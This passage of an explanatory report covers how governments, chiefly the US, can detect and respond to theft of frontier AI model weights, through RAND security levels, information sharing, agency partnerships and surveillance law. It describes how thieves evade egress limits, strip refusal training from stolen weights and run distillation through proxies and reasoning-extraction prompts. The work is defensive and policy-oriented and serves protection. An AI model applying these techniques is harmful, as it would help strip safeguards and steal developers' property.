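# How states can respond to the theft of frontier AI model weights: monitoring, consent, intervention and the decision to act

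## What is a theft of model weights, and when can anyone still stop it?

The most capable AI models, called frontier models, are stored on servers as files of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies these files has the model. Governments have begun to treat such a theft as a matter of national security, partly because a foreign intelligence service could take in hours what a company spent years building, and partly because the newest models can help with cyberattacks and dangerous biology. It is less clear what a government may legally do in response. Officials can warn the company and lend it experts, but before they can monitor its network, cut a connection or go after the copy abroad, someone must have the legal power to do so and use it in time. Many frontier developers, the companies that train these models, are in the United States, so much of the relevant law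 is American.

### What the thief has

Training is the expensive part. A developer runs an enormous amount of data through the model on thousands of specialised chips, while a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. RAND (2024), an American research institute whose security scale the industry widely uses, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. A thief pays none of this and, according to RAND, needs only two things besides the weights. The first is a set of chips to run the model, which RAND estimated at the time would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The second is the architecture, the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many of the developer's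 engineers need it, and an expert might work it out from the files.

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes most of the developer's safeguards, because they run on the developer's servers. When a customer uses the model over the internet, the developer can screen each request with separate programs, keep logs, and close the account of someone who asks for help with a weapon. The weights do include the model's training to refuse some requests, but whoever holds them can train that away. The public already has some experience of this from open-weight models, which companies such as China's Moonshot publish for anyone to download. With such a model "those safeguards are gone", Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

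Anthropic, a leading American developer, sells Fable 5 to the public but restricts Mythos 5 to invited organisations, because tests before release showed a marked increase in Mythos 5's ability to attack computer systems. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, the two models have identical weights, but Anthropic runs a wider set of screening programs around Fable 5. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

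A thief who steals a model's weights gets that model but not the developer's next one. New models arrive every few months, so the stolen copy loses its advantage over time. This limits the damage somewhat, but not by much if the thief spends those months using the copy to find flaws in other people's software.

### Theft and distillation

Politicians and newspapers also use the word "theft" for distillation, in which a company puts a great many questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers. *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, in The Straits Times, calls the first model the "teacher" and the new one the "student". The student's maker gets an imitation, often at a much lower cost, without ever seeing the teacher's weights. It violates the developer's terms of use but does not break into the developer's network.

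Distillation happens on a large scale. Anthropic said that one case involved 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026 and attributed them to the Chinese company Alibaba, as the Hungarian news site Qubit reported in *Anthropic* (2026). In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

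American documents do not always distinguish weight theft from distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in April 2026, concerns distillation despite its title. It would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that query American models and copy the results, and consider sanctions against them. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to attack a model's weights also includes distillation.

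Defending against distillation has little in common with defending against weight theft. Distillation happens through the developer's normal service, spread over many requests, and a developer can respond alone by closing accounts or changing what the model shows its users. Anthropic, for example, has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text that Fable 5 produces between steps of a task, so that a model trained on that text learns less. This does not hinder someone who copies the weights file. As ai.rud.is recounts, however, Anthropic pointed out in its August risk report that every barrier against distillation, and every tighter check on customers, makes stealing the weights more tempting by comparison.

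### The public record

No theft of a frontier model's weights by an intruder has been publicly confirmed. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence that scientists prepare for governments, recorded no confirmed case up to December 2025. A year later, the *Financial Times* reported on weak security at two leading developers, but as the Greek business site Newmoney pointed out, the newspaper was assessing their resilience and did not claim that a theft had taken place.

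RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's language model, which appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Press accounts described both as leaks, and neither is known to have involved a break-in by a foreign intelligence service.

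Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote on 30 September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and for an account of their defences. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click. Alper reported the letter in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters dispatch in French translation. She wrote that few cases of stolen weights are known, but named none. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment, and no published answer to Khanna's questions had come to light by early December.

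The absence of publicly known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Capable intruders also tend to stay hidden for years, and a developer that did discover a theft would have commercial reasons to keep it quiet. A few thefts could therefore have happened without the victims knowing or saying so.

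### How strong an attacker can developers withstand?

RAND's scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at each level can probably defeat a certain class of attacker, and each level includes the protections of those below it.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort, and capable groups for whom this target is a low priority |
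| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence services in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority for them |

RAND's measures become stricter as the attacker becomes more capable. At SL1 a company takes ordinary precautions, such as software updates and two-step logins. At SL2 it keeps weights only on servers and logs every sensitive use of them. At SL3 even authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, several people must approve sensitive actions, and the company plants decoys to catch intruders. Against the strongest states, RAND called for completely isolated networks, physical limits on how much data can leave, and purpose-built hardware that lets people use a model without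 reading its weights. Some of these measures did not exist in 2024, and RAND judged then that they might take about five years to develop. It also judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers.

Attackers vary widely in ability. In an example from a RAND press release (2024), an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most sophisticated state has more than an 80 percent chance. Both estimates assume the victim has ordinary, off-the-shelf defences.

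These scores are rough expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and the AI companies, and its scores show roughly where their opinions centred. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, the part of the scale that matters most to a government deciding whether to step in. RAND did not intend the levels as a compliance standard, so a statement that a company "is at SL3" is somebody's assessment rather than a certification.

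The most recent such assessment became public on 4 December 2026, when the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this, according to the version of its story in Daily Sabah. *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, a fuller account by Gupta, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

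The security appendix of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), as summarized by ai.rud.is, claims that the company's weights are protected against cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The claim excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that higher standard. RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as criminals, so the exclusion of sophisticated insiders is at least consistent with Rosen's "not even fully". The anonymous sources, the named critic and the company all agree that a determined state could probably get in.

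Both companies have since answered the *Financial Times* story in general terms, without giving a number on the scale. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, Anthropic accepts that it must invest more to counter advanced state threats and calls for cooperation between companies and government, while OpenAI points to several layers of protection, some of which use AI.

Closing the gap would cost money, and Rosen concedes that it could also slow the development of new models. The steps she lists are isolation from outside networks, stricter control of suppliers and less access for employees. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the law should require the companies to do more. There may also be a limit to what a company can do alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry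 and government and concludes that the laboratories face state threats that no single company can handle. Several of the team disclose that they work for a firm that sells security services to those laboratories, and the finding suits the firm's business. But it is hard to dispute, because Anthropic has said much the same about its own defences.

### Intruder inside, copy under way, copy gone

If a capable state can probably get in, much depends on how far it has got when somebody notices.

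The developer has the most options while an intruder is inside the network but has not started to copy the weights. It can revoke the passwords and keys the intruder is using, rebuild the affected machines, or move the weights out of reach. It can also wait and watch to learn who the intruder is and how many ways in there are. Waiting risks losing the weights, but so does an incomplete eviction, which leaves the intruder a way in and a reason to hurry.

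A defender can respond only to a theft it knows about, and finding out can take far longer than responding. In an incident at Anthropic in April 2026, contractors at outside data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. They used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, though nobody took weights. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But it learned about the access from an outside tip, after the path had been open for several weeks.

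Once copying has begun, someone has to interrupt the transfer by cutting the network connection, shutting down the server or suspending the account that is sending the data. If the cutoff is too broad, it may also take paying customers offline, so whoever orders it will want to be reasonably sure that a theft is under way. Interrupting the transfer is well worthwhile because each of a model's answers depends on weights throughout its layers, which makes an incomplete file far less valuable than a whole one. However, the thief keeps what has already arrived and may come back for the rest.

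The size of frontier models helps the defender. RAND assumes that the weights run to terabytes, enough for a transfer to stand out among ordinary traffic, and a developer can slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic introduced such limits, which it calls egress bandwidth controls, with its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. The limits are among the ten controls listed in its August 2026 report. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so an outsider cannot tell how long the limits would delay a real thief.

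A patient thief can get round them by sending the file slowly, in pieces, along several routes. If each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba sent back five kilobytes of text, which is only a guess, together they came to about three quarters of a terabyte over three months. At that pace, a stolen copy can be hard to distinguish from the ordinary traffic of a busy service. A thief can also carry the weights out on a portable drive, which can hold a terabyte, and cutting the network connection would not stop that. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes bribed employees and armed break-ins.

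Once a copy of the weights has left the developer's network, the developer can't get it back by changing anything on that network. It can find out which model it lost, fix the vulnerability before another model is stolen, and warn those whom the copy endangers. For a short time, there may also be a good option outside the network, because stolen data can pause on a relay server before it reaches the thief. While a single machine holds the only stolen copy, somebody with the right powers could still seize or erase it. After the thief has made duplicates, the remaining options are to make the model harder to use and the theft less worthwhile. There seems to be little practical preparation for responding to a theft. RAND left such planning out of its study, and Gekker and colleagues list incident-response playbooks as still to be developed, ranking them third among the most cost-effective projects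 in the field.

It will not be obvious which of these stages a real incident has reached. An unusual flow of data out of a server might be a theft, a backup or an engineer's mistake, and the copying of the weights may be the first sign of an intruder.

### A case with numbers

Suppose a developer in California keeps a model of one trillion parameters (individual weights) in a data centre rented from another company. The National Security Agency, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, is watching a server abroad and learns that a copy of the model is arriving there.

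The time the agency has to act depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second can move that in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. If the developer stores two bytes per parameter, both times double.

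The agency is unlikely to notice the theft at the first byte, so the last column below assumes that it notices once a quarter of the file has gone.

| Speed of the line | Time for the whole file | Time left after a quarter has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 16 hours 40 minutes |
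| 10 megabits per second | 9 days 6 hours | almost 7 days |

These times assume that the thief uses the line's full capacity throughout. In practice some capacity is always wasted, so transfers take longer. But a thief using ten slow routes at once can move data as quickly as over one fast route, so a speed limit delays the theft only if it covers every route out of the building.

The table also shows why egress limits matter to governments as well as developers. The agency's officers know about the theft but cannot cut the connection in California themselves. The owner of the data centre can cut it, but has no reason to think anything is wrong. The developer could tell at once whether the transfer is legitimate, if somebody asked. The officers must work out whose model it is, reach a person there who believes them, and get the connection cut. They have ten minutes to do this on the fastest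 line, and until the next morning at 100 megabits per second.

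## What help can a state give a developer that agrees to it?

The officers in that example cannot cut the connection themselves, but they can warn the company, which can. Most of the help a government offers a willing developer works this way. Officials supply information, people or equipment, and the developer does the rest on its own network. The developer's agreement removes most of the legal obstacles, but secrecy is still necessary and time is still short.

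### How a secret becomes a warning

A developer sees little beyond its own network. An intelligence agency may be reading the messages of the group that plans the theft, or watching a foreign server through which the group has moved other victims' data. It may also know that a foreign service has recruited one of the developer's engineers. But the agency could tell little from a burst of traffic from California without the developer, which knows which transfers are normal. The developer's engineer on duty, in turn, would not recognize the foreign server's address unless the agency shared what it knew.

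Warning a developer can expose how the NSA learned of the theft. If the developer cuts the connection minutes after the first data reaches the foreign server, the thief will wonder who noticed and may abandon the server. The NSA then loses access that may have taken years to gain and that also protects other victims. So the officers who collect such information usually need approval from someone responsible for the source before they can share it.

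Officials can declassify a version of the intelligence that doesn't reveal its source, perhaps only a network address and a time. That is often enough to stop the weights from being copied, because an engineer can look up the address in the company's logs within minutes. Officials can also give the full account to an employee with a security clearance. The company then learns who is after its weights and why, which helps it plan its defences. But the conversation has to take place in an approved room or over approved equipment, and the employee is not allowed to repeat it to an engineer who runs the servers but has no clearance.

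In Executive Order 13636 of 2013, President Obama told the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to write unclassified reports identifying the company under attack and get them to that company rapidly, though the order set no deadline. The agencies were also to pass classified reports to infrastructure operators with permission to receive them. Officials call warning the targeted company "victim notification". The warning often comes as a call or visit from the FBI or from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps government offices and companies defend their networks.

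An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argued that the agencies should look specifically for foreign states targeting AI developers and warn the companies through classified and unclassified channels. It based the proposal on an existing programme of classified briefings for infrastructure operators. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, made a similar request in December 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), she thinks the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and government expertise. Her request suggests that they do not yet get enough of either.

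Developers have recruited people who know how the agencies work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) lists a former NSA director, Paul Nakasone, on OpenAI's board and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years as its head of corporate security. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. Such people know whom to call in Washington and can help the company judge whether a caller is genuine. However, former officials do not automatically keep their clearances, and a board member is not the person who would take an urgent call at night.

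### Partnerships with "willing" companies

The broadest American offer of help is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June. Most of the memorandum concerns how the military and the intelligence agencies should buy and use AI, but one paragraph, section 4(c), covers the protection of developers' own technology. It requires the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" through the NSA's AI Security Center. It gave them 120 days, until 3 October 2026. The paragraph lists distillation as one of the threats and doesn't mention weights, but its wording, "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", is broad enough to cover them.

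The partnerships may include several kinds of help, which would matter at different times:

- **Threat intelligence.** This is the only item on the list that could by itself alert a developer to a copy under way, and it runs into all the difficulties of secrecy described above.
- **Joint AI red-team exercises.** In a red-team exercise, friendly attackers look for weaknesses before real ones do. The phrase "AI red-team" often means probing a model for dangerous answers, which does nothing for the weights. An exercise in which NSA staff try to copy a dummy weights file would show whether anybody notices.
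- **Personnel vetting.** According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they join. A company can check references, but it cannot check an applicant's name against the files of an intelligence agency. A single check at hiring would also miss someone whom a foreign service approaches two years later.
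- **Research.** The memorandum limits this to security research that companies cannot undertake alone. The purpose-built hardware that RAND called for seems a natural candidate, though it would probably come too late for today's models.
- **Physical and cyber security of data centres.** Developers rent much of their computing capacity, so the owner of the building would often have to be willing too. In the California example, a partnership with the owner would give the officers a second person to call who can cut the line.

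The same paragraph also allows the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive. The NSA offers those contractors free services, including one that blocks lookups of domain names known to be malicious. A thief would get past that filter by connecting directly to an IP address or by using a server not yet listed as malicious.

The officials must develop partnerships, but each form of help is optional and depends on available money, and developers have no right to it that they could enforce in court. The officials could meet the deadline with a few briefings. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting and recovering from data loss after an attack, but no operative part of the published text uses the term. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may use it.

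The choice of officials is also a little odd for an emergency. The memorandum does not require the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, to set up the partnerships, although these agencies usually notify victims. Homeland Security is also the lead agency for the security of the information technology sector, and a bill described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* would write that role into law. The memorandum leaves the agencies to sort out the overlap and tells them to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable". A developer that signs up with the NSA would be wise to ask which agency will contact it in an emergency.

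Two months after the deadline, no agency appears to have announced a partnership under section 4(c). Some partnerships may be secret, since neither side has much reason to tell attackers which defences it has improved. There is better evidence of talks on related subjects. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency was discussing model testing with developers and wanted "access to all the models". Access to a model lets the NSA study what the model can do, but doesn't show whether someone is copying the weights.

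"Willing" also has to be read alongside section 3(b), which directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy. That policy includes a rule that no company should be able to disable or alter an AI system on which the military depends without government approval. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year, and threat intelligence sharing is one of the permitted reasons. The exception matters because a company's cleared staff and secure rooms often depend on its having a government contract. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon over how its models may be used could still receive warnings, but only if an official grants an exception.

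### The executive order of 2 June

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its opening statement of policy includes protecting "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but the sections that follow set up two other things and do not mention weights.

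One is a voluntary review of models before release. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order forbids using this section to create a compulsory licence. The review is meant to prepare the government and operators of critical infrastructure for what users could do with a new model, and does not protect the model itself from theft.

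It could even add a little to the risk of theft. ExecutiveGov explains that access may be through a service the developer hosts or through a copy inside a government-controlled environment. A hosted service leaves the weights where they are, but a copy would give thieves a second target. The order partly addresses this risk by making access subject to requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk. Outsiders will struggle to judge whether these are adequate because, according to Semafor's *View*, the White House does not plan to publish the framework it discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, the NSA's deputy director did not say whether the arrangement was fully running or whether any developer had handed over an unreleased model.

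The other is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle, which the Treasury had to form within 30 days in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and infrastructure operators. Its participants coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and prioritize the patches. This helps protect weights, because an intruder may get in through such a flaw, and a developer that receives the patch sooner is exposed for less time. But nobody at the clearinghouse watches a developer's traffic, and a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside or interrupt a transfer.

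Developers have shown that they can pass urgent findings to the government. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in December 2026 the NSA told agencies with national security systems to strengthen their encryption after AI companies made discoveries that could weaken it. The companies disclosed their findings first, and officials then prepared advice for others. After a theft, the same people would have to share much less information, but much faster, and it would often go from the government to the developer.

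### What the agencies shared in September

In a memorandum of April 2026, the White House treated distillation as a matter for information sharing. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation, which is an example of such sharing.

The agencies named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions with American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

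The agencies also disclosed the companies' methods. According to ExecutiveGov, the companies spread their requests across the developers' own services, cloud platforms and resellers so that no single provider saw the whole campaign. They got round geographic restrictions by buying access through grey-market proxies, which the advisory calls "transfer stations". They also used prompts designed to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. The advisory lists signs that might help a developer recognise these methods, such as a subscription used far more than one customer could plausibly need.

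The agencies then asked developers to watch for anomalous accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data, and share what they see with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. Sharing is probably the most useful step, because a campaign split among five providers may look like ordinary use to each of them, but it would require fierce competitors to share information about their customers.

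An advisory suits distillation because distillation is slow. A developer that reads it a month late can still close accounts and disrupt the rest of the campaign. The agencies published this one more than a year and a half after the earliest activity it describes. They may have warned individual companies privately much sooner, but publishing an advisory required three agencies to agree on a text, decide what they could reveal, and word it for a whole industry. The thief in the California example would have finished taking the weights long before then, even over the slowest connection.

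Publishing an advisory is also the wrong method while a theft is in progress, because the thief can read it too. The developer needs a private message with an address to block and the name of an official who can answer questions. The agencies can draft this message in advance, leaving only the address and time to fill in, and agree with the developer on who will receive it. The advisory's third step could help if developers and cloud companies set up contacts for distillation that they can also use for an intrusion.

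### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

A company that finds an intruder may hesitate to tell anyone. Customers could sue over their data, a regulator could use the admission against it, and discussing the intrusion with a competitor could raise antitrust questions. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove much of this legal risk. The Act is easily confused with the agency CISA, which has the same initials.

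The Act lets a company monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, and another company's systems with that company's written consent. This applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so the company does not have to check every state's privacy rules. A developer can therefore inspect traffic leaving its own servers, or have a security firm do it. Interception law determines whether a government agency may do the monitoring. The company may also use defensive measures on these systems, such as blocking a connection, but the Act does not cover measures that break into or seriously harm somebody else's computer, so a developer could not rely on it to enter the thief's relay server and erase the stolen copy.

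The company may share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the government and with other companies. Indicators include the address of an attacking server, a piece of malicious code, the way an intruder got past a security control, and a description of what the intruder took. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows to be unrelated to the threat. An AI developer needs to do this carefully because its logs may contain customers' private conversations. The address a weights file is being sent to contains no such information, so the company can share it at once.

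In return, the company gets protection from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing that follow the Act's rules. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) also lists an antitrust exemption, protection of attorney-client privilege, and confidential treatment of commercial information. Sharing remains voluntary. The protection covers the sharing itself, so a developer could still be sued for neglecting its security.

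The Act limits how officials may use the information. Permitted uses include defending against cyber threats, preventing certain serious harms, and prosecuting a list of crimes that includes computer fraud, espionage and trade secret theft. A tip about stolen weights could therefore support a prosecution of the thief. Regulators may not use shared information to take enforcement action against the company's lawful activities, though they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. A developer is more likely to report a theft early if it trusts that regulators will not use the report as evidence in a case against it.

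The Act applies more clearly to weight theft than to distillation. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. An intruder who copies files from a private server clearly falls outside that exception. A distiller who pays for an account and sends more queries than the terms allow might fall within it, though one who uses stolen credentials probably would not. Companies that follow the agencies' advice to share information about distillation may therefore be less well protected than they assume.

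The Act is in force in early December 2026 under a stopgap funding bill, but only until 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025, at the end of its original ten years. Congress revived it on 12 November, let it expire again on 30 January 2026, and renewed it on 3 February until the end of September (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). Wiley Rein describes that renewal as retroactive to the original expiry.

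Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, opposes any long-term renewal that lacks a provision on speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026).

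It is unclear how much harm another lapse would do. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes a security executive who said that some organisations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse, though he named none. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* describes the effect on sharing as limited. Both could be right if most companies kept sharing and a few cautious ones stopped. Industry associations quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) warned that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections.

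After a lapse, the NSA could still warn a developer, and the developer could still legally call the FBI about a break-in on its own servers. But the company's lawyers would want to be consulted before the engineers sent anything, and over a fast connection the theft could be complete before that discussion ended.

### Agency staff on the developer's network

A developer can also invite the government into its systems. CISA has teams that search for intruders and help victims on request, and the FBI can collect evidence with the victim's permission. The owner first agrees in writing which systems the team may examine and what data it may take. The team then gathers logs and copies of disks, looks for traces that match known attackers, and works out how many ways in the intruder has. The owner normally removes the intruder, since its engineers know what will break if they shut something down.

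Government staff bring knowledge of the attacker, from other victims and secret sources, that a private security firm may lack. But they may also see customers' data and unreleased research, and a developer that sells abroad may have to explain their presence to foreign customers. A developer might reasonably hire a private firm to do the search and ask the government only which traces to look for.

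The response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that broke into American telephone networks, is the best-known recent case of companies and agencies working together on an intrusion. According to the law firm Wiley Rein, cooperation between the companies, the FBI and other agencies led to the intruders being contained in the United States. It also let the agencies share information with 80 other countries where the group had targeted networks. This is a favourable account from a firm that supports the 2015 Act and cites the FBI's praise for the joint effort. By then, the intrusion had been serious enough for American officials to advise the public to use encrypted messaging, according to The Cipher Brief.

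For a telephone company, containment ends much of the harm, because the spies can no longer listen to new calls. A developer gains less from it if the weights have already been stolen. A search team is most useful while an intruder is still looking for the weights. That stage can last weeks or months, and agreeing terms and putting people in place may take days. A developer that wants help while the weights are being copied would have to sign the agreement beforehand, decide which logs the team may see, and authorize an engineer on every shift to cut the connection when the team calls.

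## May a US agency monitor a developer's network?

A visiting search team mostly examines what an intruder has already done. Catching the weights as they leave the network requires monitoring traffic in real time. The developer may do this on its own systems, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 confirms. A federal agency must satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the state; the Wiretap Act, which bans almost anyone from intercepting communications; and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs surveillance for intelligence purposes inside the United States. Consent satisfies most of these rules, but the developer cannot always give it on behalf of everyone whose messages cross its network.

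The Office of Legal Counsel's *Use of the EINSTEIN 2.0 Intrusion-Detection System* (2009) is the fullest official analysis of the subject. The office is part of the Justice Department, and the rest of the executive branch generally follows its opinions. The Department of Homeland Security placed EINSTEIN 2.0, a set of sensors, on the internet connections of civilian federal agencies to look for intruders. The Bush administration approved it in January 2009, and the Obama administration agreed seven months later in the office's *Reaffirming Use of the EINSTEIN 2.0 Intrusion-Detection System* (2009). Both opinions give the government's view of its own programme on its own networks. A sensor at a private AI company would raise some of the same questions and several harder ones.

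### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Under the Supreme Court's definition, officials conduct a search when they intrude on privacy that someone actually expects and that society accepts as reasonable. The Office of Legal Counsel applied this definition and concluded that internet users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the addresses they connect to or the total volume they send, because they give this information to the carrier, much as they write an address on an envelope. The Office assumed that users do have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the contents of a message in transit, as with a sealed letter.

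This division helps a government looking for stolen weights, because addresses and volumes are enough to reveal a terabyte going to an unfamiliar server. However, the opinions predate *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a phone company's long-term records of where a customer's phone has been. Appeals courts have mostly continued to treat internet addresses as unprotected. A months-long record of who uses a chatbot, and when, would be easier to challenge than a record of which servers a data centre sends files to.

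An agency needs a warrant to read contents unless it has consent or another exception applies. The Office thought that requiring a warrant for each scan would defeat the purpose of a system meant to raise an alarm within moments. It relied on consent and on the "special needs" exception, which covers some searches that serve a purpose other than ordinary law enforcement. The special needs argument depended heavily on the government's position as an employer protecting its own computers. An agency monitoring a private company's connection could not easily make that argument, so it would have to rely more on consent.

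Consent must also be voluntary. A federal employee who refuses to click "I agree" probably cannot log on, and the Office acknowledged that it is debatable whether agreement under such pressure is voluntary. It answered that the government may make accepting a search a condition of employment only if the search is reasonable. It considered EINSTEIN reasonable because the sensors looked only for known malicious code, and it compared them to metal detectors at airports. A developer's consent could raise a similar doubt if, for example, officials had threatened to end its government contracts unless it accepted a sensor.

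### When a company acts for the state

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a developer that searches its own network on its own initiative needs no warrant. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) that officials may then look at what a private search has found, as long as they do not search further than the private party did.

But a company that searches on the government's behalf becomes its agent, even without a formal order, and the constitutional limits then apply to the company too. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed railways to carry out but did not require. The government had removed the legal obstacles to the tests, made clear that it wanted them, and asked to share the results.

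The federal appeals court that covers California decides whether a company searched as a government agent by considering whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the police or had its own reasons. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), it held that Yahoo and Facebook had not acted as agents when they searched a user's accounts for signs of child exploitation, because they had business reasons to keep such activity off their services. A developer has a strong reason to guard its most valuable files, so it can probably add a suspicious address from the FBI to its alarms and remain a private actor. It is more likely to be treated as an agent if officials choose which customers' conversations it opens, tell it how long to continue, and collect the results.

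### The Wiretap Act

The Wiretap Act (18 U.S.C. 2511) makes it a crime to intentionally intercept an electronic communication unless an exception applies. It binds federal officials as well as private companies. Intercepting means acquiring the contents with a device, and electronic communications include transfers of data of any kind, so the Act covers the transfer of a weights file as well as an email.

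EINSTEIN's sensors made a temporary copy of all the traffic, searched the copy and promptly deleted most of it. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that making the copy was itself an interception. An agency therefore cannot avoid the Act by promising to delete innocent traffic within seconds. It needs an exception before the sensor starts copying, and three of the Act's exceptions could matter in a weight theft.

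#### A provider protecting its own system

A company that provides a communication service may intercept messages on it when this is necessary to protect its own rights or property. The courts developed this exception in the 1970s, in cases about "blue boxes", devices that let callers avoid paying for long-distance calls. A telephone company could record short stretches of a call to catch the fraud, but a court objected when one company recorded every call in full.

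A developer that runs its own network can probably use the provider exception to look for its weights in outgoing traffic. Its landlord cannot use the exception to look for the developer's weights, because it covers only the provider's own property. The 2015 Act allows the landlord to do so if the developer consents in writing. The provider exception also does not support a permanent feed to the government, because the provider may pass on only what it needs to protect itself. The Office thought there was a strong argument for applying the exception to EINSTEIN, but warned that courts had rarely considered how it applies to computer networks.

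#### The consent of one party

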